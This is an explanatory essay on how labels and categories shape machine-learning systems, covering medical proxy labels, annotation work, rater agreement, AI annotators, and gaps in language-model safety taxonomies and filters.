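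Coston proposes a statistical test to run before deployment. The developer names something the model should not be predicting, such as race, and checks whether the model predicts the intended outcomes significantly better than it predicts that. A university admissions model passed this test for gender but not for race. A model that fails may still predict the intended outcomes better, because the test can miss a real difference. The test also depends on someone thinking of the wrong target in advance, and a developer who considers cost a reasonable measure of need is unlikely to name cost.

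### Pain in the knee

Doctors usually judge the severity of knee arthritis by a grade from 0 to 4 that a radiologist assigns to an X-ray. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which can suggest that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress.

Slides published by the US National Academies summarise how Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation by changing the label. They trained a neural network on about 25,000 X-rays to predict the pain that patients themselves reported in each knee, and tested it on 1,295 other patients. They then fitted

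pain = a + b × race + d × severity

where b is the racial gap in pain that remains between patients with equally severe arthritis. If the severity measure captures the causes of the extra pain, b shrinks. Pain scores run from 0 to 100.

| Measure of severity | Remaining racial gap (points) | Racial gap explained | Income gap explained | Education gap explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – | – | – |
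| Radiologist's grade | 9.7 | 9% | 16% | 8% |
| Network trained on reported pain | 6.1 | 43% | 32% | 30% |

The network explained nearly five times as much of the racial gap as the standard grade did, from the same X-rays. This improvement depended on who was in the training data as well as on the label. When the team removed all Black patients, the network explained only 2.3 times as much as the grade, compared with 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included them.

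The choice of measure could affect who gets surgery. If surgeons required both severe pain and severe arthritis, replacing the grade with the network's score would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify from 11 to 22 percent. This estimate is speculative because the team did not observe surgeons' decisions or test whether the additional patients would benefit. The network also predicts individual pain weakly, accounting for 16 percent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 percent for the grade.

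### Are illness and pain better labels?

Records of illness are also biased because they leave out diseases that no doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) attributes these gaps to poor care and barriers to access, and calls measurement bias inevitable. The same barriers lower a patient's costs, so a model trained on diagnoses will make some of the same errors as one trained on costs.

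To address this, Obermeyer and colleagues also compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement. At the same risk score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. This strongly supports their main finding, although only patients who visit a clinic have test results. If Black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed, the true gap in health is probably larger than reported.

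Illness is also a substitute for the measure the programme needs, which is how much each patient would gain from extra care. A very sick patient might gain little. The researchers acknowledge that health systems assume the sickest patients benefit most. Testing that assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

A different objection to self-reported pain is that people may describe the same pain differently, and the network might have learned to recognise Black patients' knees instead of damage. Predicting pain from X-rays doesn't rule this out, because neural networks can pick up traces of where and how someone took an X-ray, or of who the patient is. A team led by Dartmouth Health used X-rays from the same collection to train models that predicted, with some success, whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The argument in the National Academies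 slides that if an image of the knee predicts pain, then the pain is in the knee, is therefore too hasty.

Pierson's team found that the network predicted pain more accurately than the grade among Black patients alone and among other patients alone, so it was not merely recognising race. The team also trained the network on four of the five study sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network still explained 31 percent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7 percent for the grade. The X-rays therefore probably contain signs of pain that the grade misses, but the team could not identify them.

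### One label, several diseases

A label can name the right disease but omit the difference that matters most to patients. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for the medical version of a merged category, in which one label covers unrecognised groups of cases.

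In one study, a model for detecting hip fractures missed only 1.9 percent of them. A radiologist then sorted the 643 fractures in the test by type. The model had missed 10 percent of the subtle ones, though this figure is imprecise because there were only 38. Subtle fractures made up 6 percent of all the fractures but about a third of the misses.

Collapsed lungs are a more worrying case. Doctors often treat them by inserting a drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In a large public collection of chest X-rays, treated and untreated collapsed lungs have the same label, and 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test images had a drain. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

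| Collapsed lungs | AUC |
|---|---|
| All | 0.87 |
| With a drain | 0.94 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 |

The model did worst on the patients who still needed treatment. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. The label accurately records whether a patient has a collapsed lung, but it is a poor measure of urgency because it doesn't distinguish treated patients from untreated ones. The model can therefore reduce its loss just as well by recognising the chest drain used in treatment as by recognising the disease.

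Uneven labelling can have a similar effect. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", the original labels marked 92 percent of fractures as abnormal but only 60 percent of degenerative joint disease cases. A model trained on them had an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative disease, compared with 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists leave out findings they consider unimportant. If so, the gap would be fairly harmless, since the disease is seldom urgent or unexpected, but the model would also reproduce the radiologists' judgment of what is worth reporting.

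A radiologist discovered the problem with drains by reviewing the model's mistakes. A breakdown by age or sex would not have revealed it, because the dataset did not record drains. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) makes the same criticism of the standard way of checking medical models, and other researchers are developing algorithms that search for unrecorded groups in which models fail. Such failures still occur. When Modenesi and colleagues tested two public chest X-ray models for fluid around the lungs, they found no detectable error on average, but in one group of similar images, 3 percent of the total, both models understated the probability of fluid by 23 to 28 percentage points.

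## Who writes the categories, and what do annotators add?

The client who pays for the labels usually writes the categories. Annotators use their own judgement when the instructions don't cover a case, but they can add a missing category only if someone above them agrees. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes this hierarchy, drawing on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies and 24 interviews with annotators, managers and people who use labelled images. One company, in Buenos Aires, employed about 200 people, mostly young and from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, had about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East.

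### From a client's need to a finished label

| Step | Who does it | How a new category could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the need | Client | The client adds it |
| Writing the guideline | Client, or a vendor (the annotation company) on its behalf | The vendor proposes it and the client agrees |
| Labelling | Annotators | An annotator raises the problem with a reviewer |
| Checking for consistency | Reviewers, team leaders and quality analysts | They pass the question up to the client |
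| Preparing the data for training | Client's engineers | They order new labelling |

A reviewer in Buenos Aires said she took annotators' questions to her team leader, who took them to the quality department, which asked the client if necessary. At both companies, annotators with doubts were more likely to ask a superior than to settle them among themselves. When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, most answers amounted to doing what the client expects.

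Vendors sometimes have more say, as when Scale AI helped decide the taxonomy for nuScenes. At the last step, removing a category is much easier than adding one. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites a finding that 42 percent of experiments excluded minorities by dropping categories with few people.

### Three projects

The Sofia company labelled photographs of damaged cars for a Spanish client. The client supplied step-by-step instructions and the software, in which annotators picked the damaged part from a list in a sidebar. The annotators' manager did not know what the labels were for and had not asked. Someone in his position can check whether a label follows the instructions, but can hardly judge whether the list leaves out something that matters.

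A second client wanted labels for faces in photographs like those on a mobile phone. Its instructions, a short email, listed two sexes, four age bands and seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The list had no separate category for people from the Middle East, where almost all of the company's annotators came from. The client may have meant "Caucasian" to include them, which would make it a merged category. The project manager said nobody had asked him any questions about the project, and the annotators told the researchers the work was straightforward.

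In Buenos Aires, a potential client asked for a count of the vehicles entering a petrol station and left the categories to the annotation team. The team began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Annotators then suggested pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, and the team leader and a quality analyst approved them. The team also debated whether ambulances and police cars needed their own categories. So annotators can add categories when asked. But the freedom made them uneasy, and the analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

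Miceli and colleagues conclude that the client's interests influence labels more than research on annotators' personal biases suggests. They deliberately chose companies with traditional hierarchies, where they expected decisions to be easier to trace, so it isn't surprising that hierarchy was prominent. In a later study, *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) found much the same on online platforms. They examined 210 instruction documents and interviewed 41 data workers, six managers and eight machine-learning practitioners, with fieldwork covering three platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. They found that clients used instructions to impose their own ways of sorting data, and that workers who depended on the income had little choice but to comply.

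How managers measure the work may also discourage annotators from asking questions. For *Making Data Work Count*, Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues observed two outsourcing centres in India that managed tasks, time, quality and workers' performance by counting. An annotator who stops to ask about an unlisted object probably looks slow by such measures. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) criticises clients for relying on improvised qualification tests that don't respect workers' expertise.

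Smart and colleagues compare annotation with the computerised psychology experiments that spread in the 1970s, which presented standard material on a screen and measured accuracy and response time. Critics doubted that the results applied outside the laboratory, and Smart and colleagues have the same doubt about labels. They argue that psychology has relied too heavily on participants from rich Western societies, whereas most annotators live in poorer countries and apply categories from rich ones. Their argument draws on history and social theory, and they did not test how much this division between annotators and categories changes the labels.

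Annotators still influence the result. Scheuerman, Woodruff and Brubaker (2025), in *How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, interviewed and observed freelancers and employees of outsourcing companies who collect and label data about people's identities. The workers' backgrounds affected their decisions, and social biases entered the data when the client's instructions did not address them. This is compatible with the earlier fieldwork, because a client can set the categories and still leave annotators to decide who belongs in each one.

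### Categories without an explanation

Engineers who download a dataset often cannot find out why it has the categories it does. In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) searched 277 papers on facial analysis for mentions of databases and examined the documentation of 92 image databases. Of these, 33 labelled the gender of the person in every image, and 15 of the 33 also labelled race. The researchers checked whether the documentation gave a source for the categories, such as earlier research, and whether it described how annotators had applied them.

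| What the documentation explains | Race (15 databases) | Gender (33 databases) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the categories and labelling process | 3 | 2 |
| Labelling process only | 3 | 2 |
| Neither | 9 | 29 |

Sixty percent of the databases with race labels and 88 percent of those with gender labels had no description of the labeling process, even though a sentence about who looked at the images could count as one.

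Some category lists are strange. The Radboud Faces Database has two racial categories, "Caucasian" and "Moroccan". PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures, has the labels "male" and "attractive woman", but no label for women in general or for attractive men. If a dataset does not explain its categories, an engineer cannot tell whether a group is absent because of a decision, an oversight or a lack of photographs, even if the existing labels are correct.

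Categories can also pass from one dataset to the next. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, built to provide more diverse face data, labels everyone as male or female because the systems it tests use those two labels. "Gender Shades", the paper that introduced the benchmark, acknowledges this limitation. The choice was reasonable for testing those systems, but it meant the benchmark could not measure how they treated anyone outside the two categories.

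### Annotators copy the examples

Clients usually illustrate their instructions with examples, and annotators imitate those examples. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 benchmarks that test how well models understand written English. Annotators had written the test items, mostly questions, after reading a few examples. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common wording in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the finished data.

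| Benchmark | Common wording | Samples with it (%) | Test items with it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (event duration) | "How long…" | 100 | 87.6 |
| CLARIQ | "Are you…", "Would you…", "Do you…" | 72.2 | 89.0 |
| Quoref | "What is the name…" | 36.4 | 60.0 |
| HybridQA | "Which…" | 29.4 | 15.1 |
| Average of all the benchmarks | | 72.7 | 62.0 |

Some wordings may be natural for the task, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. To check this, the researchers compared questions that annotators wrote for MC-TACO and Quoref with and without samples. The common wording appeared much less often without samples, so the samples did influence what annotators wrote.

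Test scores were higher as a result. Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks and scored them from 0 to 100. Their smaller models averaged 56.4 on items with the common wording and 52.4 on the rest. For the larger models the gap was only 1.4 points. On Quoref, the smaller model scored 86.7 on items with the common wording and 73.1 on the others. If 60 percent of the test has that wording, the overall score is

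0.6 × 86.7 + 0.4 × 73.1 ≈ 81

which overstates by about 8 points how well the model handles questions phrased in other ways.

The gap was much larger when the researchers trained only on items with the common wording. The smaller models' average score fell from 55.9 on familiar wording to 42.2 on the rest. On DROP, which tests reasoning with numbers, the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Training on all the DROP items removed this gap, so enough variety in the training data can prevent it.

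These annotators were writing questions, not labelling street images, and repeated wording is not the same as leaving someone out. But the finding suggests a risk for any guideline with examples. If every sample picture of a pedestrian shows someone upright, annotators may well skip a man sitting on the kerb, even if the written definition includes him. A client could test this by giving two groups of annotators the same definition with different pictures and comparing whom they label.

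### Who the annotators are

Some labels depend on the annotator's values or experience, particularly labels for insults and danger. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They cite Sap and colleagues (2022) among many who regard this subjectivity as a major challenge. Munir and colleagues' review reports that people flag hate speech noticeably more often when it is aimed at their own race. It also describes research in the Global South in which men's perceptions of street safety missed risks that women experienced.

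The client's choice of annotators therefore matters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reports that the people who judged chatbot replies for Anthropic's 2022 preference data all lived in the United States. Of these, 68 percent were white, about 80 percent were 45 or younger, and more than 70 percent had an undergraduate or master's education.

When annotators disagree, many projects keep the majority's label. Suppose a phrase insults a group that makes up a tenth of the annotators. Everyone in the group recognises the insult, and nobody else does. If three randomly chosen annotators judge each message, the majority will mark the insult only if at least two of them belong to the group. The chance of that is

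3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

So the final labels record only 2.8 percent of the insults, although a tenth of the annotators would recognise every one of them.

Keeping all three labels preserves much more information. If each annotator has a 10 percent chance of marking an insult, 27 percent of the insults will have a mark from at least one annotator (1 − 0.9³). But a model trained on all the individual labels will learn a score of about 0.1 for the phrase, because the score settles at the rate at which annotators mark it. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 will still let the phrase through. Keeping the individual labels preserves the minority's judgement in the data, but this protects the minority only if the developer uses that information.

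A method called jury learning predicts how particular kinds of annotator would judge a message and lets the developer choose the mix of annotators. Gordon and colleagues report that changing the mix altered 14 percent of decisions about whether content was toxic. Someone still has to choose the jury, and the method's predictions for a group will be poor if few of its members labelled anything.

Annotators can also disagree because of mistakes or tiredness. Asking the same person again later helps to distinguish these cases from real differences of opinion, because people are more likely to repeat a considered view than a mistake. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported such a check.

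Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *Label from Somewhere* (2026), 30 crowd workers reflected on how their social position affected their judgements of language-model output. Their answers gave more detail than a list of demographic categories, and the exercise led some to change their view. It also required emotional exposure, which is a real burden on people paid by the task.

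### Why agreement misses an omission

Annotation teams often judge quality by how often annotators agree, but agreement can't reveal a missing category if all the annotators work around it in the same way. Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 people in street images: 700 on foot, 270 on bicycles and 30 in wheelchairs. The schema has only "pedestrian" and "cyclist". If both annotators label all 30 wheelchair users "cyclist" because nothing fits better, they agree on every item, and their kappa score, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is a perfect 1.

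| Labels for the 30 wheelchair users | Agreement on all 1,000 people (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| No category; both annotators choose "cyclist" | 100 | 1.00 |
| No category; one chooses "cyclist", the other "pedestrian" | 97 | 0.93 |
| Category added; each annotator uses it for 24 of the 30 | 99.2 | 0.98 |

In the last row, both annotators identify 20 wheelchair users, one of them identifies another eight, and both still label the other two as cyclists. This schema gives by far the most useful labels, since 28 of the 30 people have at least one correct label. But the annotators agree less often than in the first row, so a manager who wants the highest agreement would choose the first row's schema, which hides wheelchair users.

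The disagreement in the middle row is a useful warning, because a reviewer who looked through the 30 disputed items would find a wheelchair user in every one. But a common response to disagreement is to make the annotators consistent. The company in Sofia held "alignment meetings" when workers' labels conflicted. If such a meeting settled on "cyclist", agreement would rise to 100 percent and the warning would disappear. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as annotators' error and refused to pay for the work. An annotator who can lose pay for an unusual answer has a good reason to choose the expected one.

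One of their interviewees described how a project gave up information to get coders to agree. Her team was labelling gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, and coders could not agree whether an exchange with several interruptions counted once or three times. The team chose to label longer passages, which improved agreement. But a claim about a woman's sexual behaviour that a lawyer repeated three times now counted once, although the interviewee thought repetition affects listeners.

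Three workers judged each picture in PubFig, and the database kept only labels on which all three agreed. This was a strict check against careless work, but even unanimous agreement could not reveal that the list had no label for women in general.

Harvey and colleagues recommend checking labels for what social scientists call content validity, meaning whether they cover the whole concept they are meant to measure. For street images, that means asking who uses the street before asking whether two annotators label the same image alike. They also suggest letting annotators report that they cannot label an item. With a "none of these fits" option, the annotators in the first row might have set the 30 wheelchair users aside.

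### AI annotators

AI models now produce many labels, and people check some of them. A model that must choose from a fixed list will reproduce the list's omissions. If the only options are "pedestrian" and "cyclist", it has to label a wheelchair user as one or the other, even if it would describe the same picture correctly in its own words. Two copies of the same model will probably make the same choice, so their agreement would be even less informative than agreement between two people.

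The evidence on how well AI annotators work is mixed. Harvey and colleagues found that AI annotators can prevent mistakes that people make when tired or inattentive, but two interviewees said the remaining errors were harder to explain. The paper also cites experiments in which small changes to a prompt's wording produced very different labels. A client's instructions may therefore matter even more when the annotator is a model.

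Having people check the labels may not help much. Munir and colleagues conclude that workers are more likely to confirm a plausible suggestion than to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. A worker might accept "cyclist" for a wheelchair user, for example, if the other available labels fit worse. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people working with a language model adopted its labels even where they would have chosen differently on their own.

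Checkers will also see few members of a rare group. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found that wheelchair users made up between 0.04 and 0.09 percent of the people in most driving datasets. If a model labels a million people in street images and staff check a random 1 percent, those 10,000 people would include four to nine wheelchair users at these rates. An alert checker could notice a problem from that many cases, but could not measure how often it occurs.

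Developers use AI models to filter large image collections, which can leave people out before labelling begins. In their review, Munir and colleagues report that one common filter removes images of LGBTQ+ people and older women at higher rates than images of others. Annotators, human or AI, never see the removed images. The review also reports that language models consistently underestimate subtle insults that disabled people flag. The category exists in that case, but the models apply it less often than disabled people would.

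A researcher could easily test whether AI annotators inherit a schema's gaps by giving a model the same pictures of wheelchair users twice, once with a fixed list of categories and once with the option to add a category. If the model adds "wheelchair user" in the second run, the fixed list caused the omission in the first. AI also makes it cheaper to add a missing category. This once meant paying people to go through every image again, but a model can relabel the whole collection overnight, and human annotators can concentrate on the images where it applies the new category or its confidence is low.

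## Whose harm do language-model safety labels name?

Safety labels for language models mostly cover harm to the user, to another identifiable person, to groups with certain traits, or to the public. A chatbot can demean a group defined by other traits and still pass a safety test. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that the industry association MLCommons built as a common standard. The benchmark's rules forbid demeaning people for their "sensitive personal characteristics" but allow it for their profession, politics or criminal history.

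### Where the categories come in

AILuminate's list of 12 kinds of harm is a hazard taxonomy. Developers apply lists like this at four points.

| Stage | What the categories decide |
|---|---|
| Pretraining filter | Which web text the model learns from |
| Preference judgements | Which of two answers earns the higher reward |
| Refusal training and safety classifiers | Which requests and answers the system blocks |
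| Test set | Which failures lower the score |

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a separate model that checks the messages a chatbot receives and sends.

One set of categories can govern all four stages. *Detectors for Safe and Reliable LLMs* (Achintalwar, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2024) describes small classifiers that IBM built for particular harms, such as explicit hate. IBM designed them to filter pretraining text, supply a training signal, moderate a model in use and score it on benchmarks. Reusing them saves work, but a harm without a detector could be missed at every stage. To widen its list, the team tried to detect stigma, such as refusing to hire a babysitter because of her facial scars. It found little or no labelled data, so it had a language model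 write examples based on a list of stigmas from psychology.

### One insult at every stage

Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a notice telling tenants that people with criminal records are vermin who shouldn't live near families. A call for violence would put the notice in AILuminate's violent crime category, but the notice doesn't contain one.

Web text like this probably gets through pretraining filters. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four well-known filters. One looks for slurs, mainly racial and misogynist, and another for sexual words, so neither would flag "vermin". The other two are classifiers for toxic or abusive language and might flag it. Removing the text might not help, since a model trained without examples of contempt for former prisoners may be worse at recognising it.

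Annotators usually make preference judgements under someone else's rules. AILuminate's guideline requires people who rate chatbot answers to apply the policy whatever their personal views, so a rater who finds the notice cruel would still have to mark it acceptable. Those ratings are used for the benchmark, but a laboratory could give the same instruction to people who compare answers for a reward model.

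A common kind of reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

which means that r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). Let A be a polite refusal and B the landlord's notice. If the guideline names the harm and 95 percent of raters prefer the refusal, the refusal scores about 2.9 higher. If the guideline doesn't name it, one might expect the two answers to score the same. But the notice does what the landlord asked, so raters who judge only helpfulness will favour it. If 80 percent do, the notice scores 1.4 higher, and training makes the chatbot more willing to write it. The missing label pushes the score the wrong way, as it does for an unlabelled pedestrian.

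At the classifier stage, the landlord's conversation might go through Llama Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Meta. Llama Guard takes a conversation and a list of categories and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", with the codes of any categories the text violates. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the wording of 14 categories. The hate category lists eleven traits: race, colour, ethnicity, national origin, caste, religion, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious illness. It does not list criminal record, age or income.

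Another sentence in the same category prohibits content that perpetuates negative stereotypes, without listing any traits. A classifier that gave this sentence full weight might block the notice. *Llama Guard 3 8B*, Microsoft's catalogue page for one version of the model, defines hate by the eleven traits alone. Developers can also rewrite the categories in the prompt, so anyone who thinks of former prisoners can add them without retraining the classifier.

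The last stage is the test, for which AILuminate's official dataset has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. According to MLCommons, the top grade, "Excellent", requires that fewer than 0.1 percent of a chatbot's answers break the rules. A chatbot that wrote the landlord's notice every time could earn that grade. MLCommons says it leaves bias out of this version because detecting bias takes a longer context or repeated interactions.

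Other researchers have built tests for groups that the main taxonomies omit. *SocialStigmaQA* (2023) draws on a list of 93 stigmas from psychology, including facial scars and being childless by choice. *WarBias* (2026) covers 120 stereotypes about military veterans and people displaced within their own country, such as the claim that they constantly depend on assistance. Llama Guard's hate category names neither group, and "national origin" doesn't cover people who fled from one part of a country to another. These tests can expose a gap in a model only if its developers choose to run them.

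Projects also reuse each other's taxonomies. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a small classifier whose categories combine AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven, so that each has enough training examples. A good reason to start from a public standard is that it makes results comparable across systems. The new classifier also covers some harmful advice that AILuminate's categories don't, so a team can still extend a list it inherits.

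### Whom does each category protect?

Most taxonomies sort harms by subject, such as weapons or privacy, but sorting them by who is harmed makes the gaps easier to see. The table roughly sorts the harms in AILuminate, Llama Guard and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* this way. The policy is a set of rules for people who use Anthropic's models, not a labelling scheme, but it shows whose harm Anthropic has named.

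| Who is protected | AILuminate | Llama Guard | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Self-harm, specialised advice | Self-harm, specialised advice | Self-harm, eating disorders, high-risk advice |
| Another person | Violent and sex crimes, defamation, privacy | The same | Violence, harassment, humiliation, privacy, intimate images |
| A group | Hate, for sensitive personal characteristics | Hate, for eleven traits | Hateful behaviour; discrimination, with eight traits as examples |
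| The public | Indiscriminate weapons, electoral advice | Indiscriminate weapons, false information about voting | Weapons, infrastructure, disinformation, elections |

The policy gives a former prisoner more protection than the two taxonomies do. It forbids using the models to shame, humiliate or harass individuals, whatever the reason. Its list of protected attributes begins with "including", which leaves room for others. It also names animals and Anthropic's own models as possible victims of abuse. But broad wording is harder to apply consistently, because two annotators are more likely to disagree about what counts as humiliation than about whether caste is on a list.

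Some categories protect the person asking but not the person affected. Suppose the landlord wants legal advice on evicting a tenant. AILuminate accepts the advice if it comes with a disclaimer warning the landlord not to rely on it. No category covers the tenant, who might lose her home because the advice was wrong. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls people like her indirect stakeholders. Another example in the paper is a patient whose doctor uses a language model to take notes. The paper offers no formula for deciding which indirect stakeholders come first, but suggests starting with those most likely to suffer harm and those with little say in the design. Anthropic's policy covers some indirect stakeholders. If a company uses Anthropic's models to recommend refusing a loan, a qualified person must review the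 recommendation and the applicant must be told that AI was involved.

AILuminate's rule on disclaimers also uses a substitute for harm, because it measures how cautious an answer sounds more than how much harm it could do. Raters check whether an answer on medicine, law, finance or voting contains advice and a disclaimer, but they don't check whether the advice is true. An answer that gives the correct dose of a medicine fails if it has no disclaimer, even though a wrong dose with one would pass. The rule is still practical, since most raters can't check a dose.

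Exact definitions leave smaller gaps. AILuminate counts a damaging falsehood as defamation if its subject is alive and allows it if the subject died at least 25 years ago, so neither rule covers someone who died last year. AILuminate's privacy category covers information that could threaten someone's physical, digital or financial security. Revealing a colleague's abortion may not count, although Llama Guard's broader wording, "sensitive, personal information about private individuals", would probably include it.

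### White men and black children

A list of traits also needs a rule for people who fit more than one description. In 2017 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published slides that Facebook had used to train its moderators. According to one slide, the company's hate-speech rules protected white men but not female drivers or black children.

Facebook protected race and sex but not age or occupation. A group defined by two traits had protection only if both traits did. With 1 for protected and 0 for unprotected,

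protected(A and B) = protected(A) × protected(B)

White men score 1 × 1 = 1 and black children score 1 × 0 = 0. Under this rule, describing a group more precisely can remove its protection but never add any. An insult aimed at all black people broke the rules, but the same insult aimed only at black children didn't.

The rule probably appealed to the company because it gave a large workforce a definite answer in every case. Facebook later published broader standards that protected subsets of a protected group and treated age as protected when it appeared alongside another protected trait, so Black children were covered. The standards made an exception for people described as having committed violent crimes or sexual offences.

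Annotators face a similar question when they apply the hazard taxonomies, although these don't multiply traits in this way. AILuminate forbids demeaning people "on the basis of" a sensitive characteristic but permits it on the basis of criminal history. If the landlord's notice were about black former prisoners, an annotator would have to decide whether the insult was based on race or on the criminal record. A writer who wanted to insult black people could mention only the criminal record and leave readers to infer the race.

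### What filters and guardrails remove

A filter that blocks words naming a group can remove text about that group along with the abuse. In 2021, Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a large cleaned collection of web text whose makers had deleted pages containing any word on a blocklist. Stranisci and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such blocklists suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of identities and body parts.

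The June 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues extends this work to newer systems. They ran sentences from 102,727 English documents in Common Crawl, a public web archive, through the four filters and three guardrails: Llama Guard, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They compared the results for sentences that mentioned different genders and regions of origin. The table gives the percentage that each system flagged. The sexual-word list is the one from C4.

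| Sentences mentioning | Sexual-word list | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47.3 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |

All four systems flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. The slur list instead flagged fewer of the sentences about transgender people (3.5 percent) than of those about cisgender people (5.7 percent), because it contains no words aimed at transgender people. A pipeline that uses both lists could therefore discard a sex-education page about transgender people and keep a page that insults them.

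These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, so they don't show how much of all web text about each group the systems would remove. This selection can also distort comparisons. Suppose a word list flags 60 of 1,000 sentences about group A and the same number about group B. The other filters flag no more sentences about A, but 60 more about B. Among flagged sentences, the word list's rate is then 100 percent for A and 50 percent for B, although it treated them identically. The figures for Central Americans look especially odd, with 99.3 percent of these sentences containing a sexual word. Repeated text from a few adult websites could explain this result. The gap for transgender people is more convincing because it fits the earlier finding on C4.

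Stranisci and colleagues also had two linguistics students annotate 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences a filter had flagged and 91.3 percent of those a guardrail had flagged. One of the audit's examples is a film review that mentions an African-American drag queen. The two percentages aren't error rates for the whole web, since the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. Two students are also too few to represent the groups concerned. They agreed on 85 percent of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.46.

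The filters also missed harms that weren't on their lists. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail judged between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe. Two thirds of the sentences Llama Guard judged unsafe concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters covers. Among the guardrails, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately well (kappa 0.60), but Llama Guard agreed much less with either (0.34 and 0.30). Because the three models are similar in size, Stranisci and colleagues suspect that their different taxonomies explain part of the disagreement.

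### A category can exist in English only

A harm may have a category in the taxonomy but no labelled examples in the language a person speaks. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French. The datasets used at least ten non-equivalent labelling schemes. Some sorted posts into hateful, abusive and neutral, for example, while others had 12 categories of hazard. The researchers mapped all the schemes onto six kinds of harm and recorded whether the text was native, meaning written by people in that language.

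| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native |
| Self-harm | None | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Extremism | None | Native (partial) | Translated |
| Sexual content | Translated | Culturally adapted translation | Native |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated | Native | Translated |

French and Swahili each have native examples for four of the six harms, and Hausa has them for two. No Hausa dataset has a label for self-harm. This omission affects users themselves, whom the English taxonomies are designed to protect. People often talk about suicide indirectly, and a translated English example won't teach a classifier the phrases that Hausa speakers use.

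The amount of data a language has doesn't fully explain the pattern. Swahili has native examples of misinformation because local researchers collected them around an election, while French has none. Totals can also mislead. One Swahili resource has a reported total of 101,014 labelled items, but it combines three existing collections.

Translation doesn't always close the gap. One project used the same steps to translate documents into Hausa and Swahili, and set a minimum quality score of 70. Its Swahili policy documents scored 93.3 and its Hausa ones 66.4. The project released the Hausa documents anyway, in a collection that it presents as covering ten African languages comparably.

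Onuoha and colleagues audited data, so their table doesn't show how chatbots behave in Hausa. A model can carry over to Hausa much of what it has learned in English. They cite one direct comparison, in which models refused about 90 percent of harmful prompts in English and 40 percent in Hausa, but the test had only 14 prompts per language. Only one annotator judged the gaps in each dataset, though the team jointly reviewed the doubtful cases.

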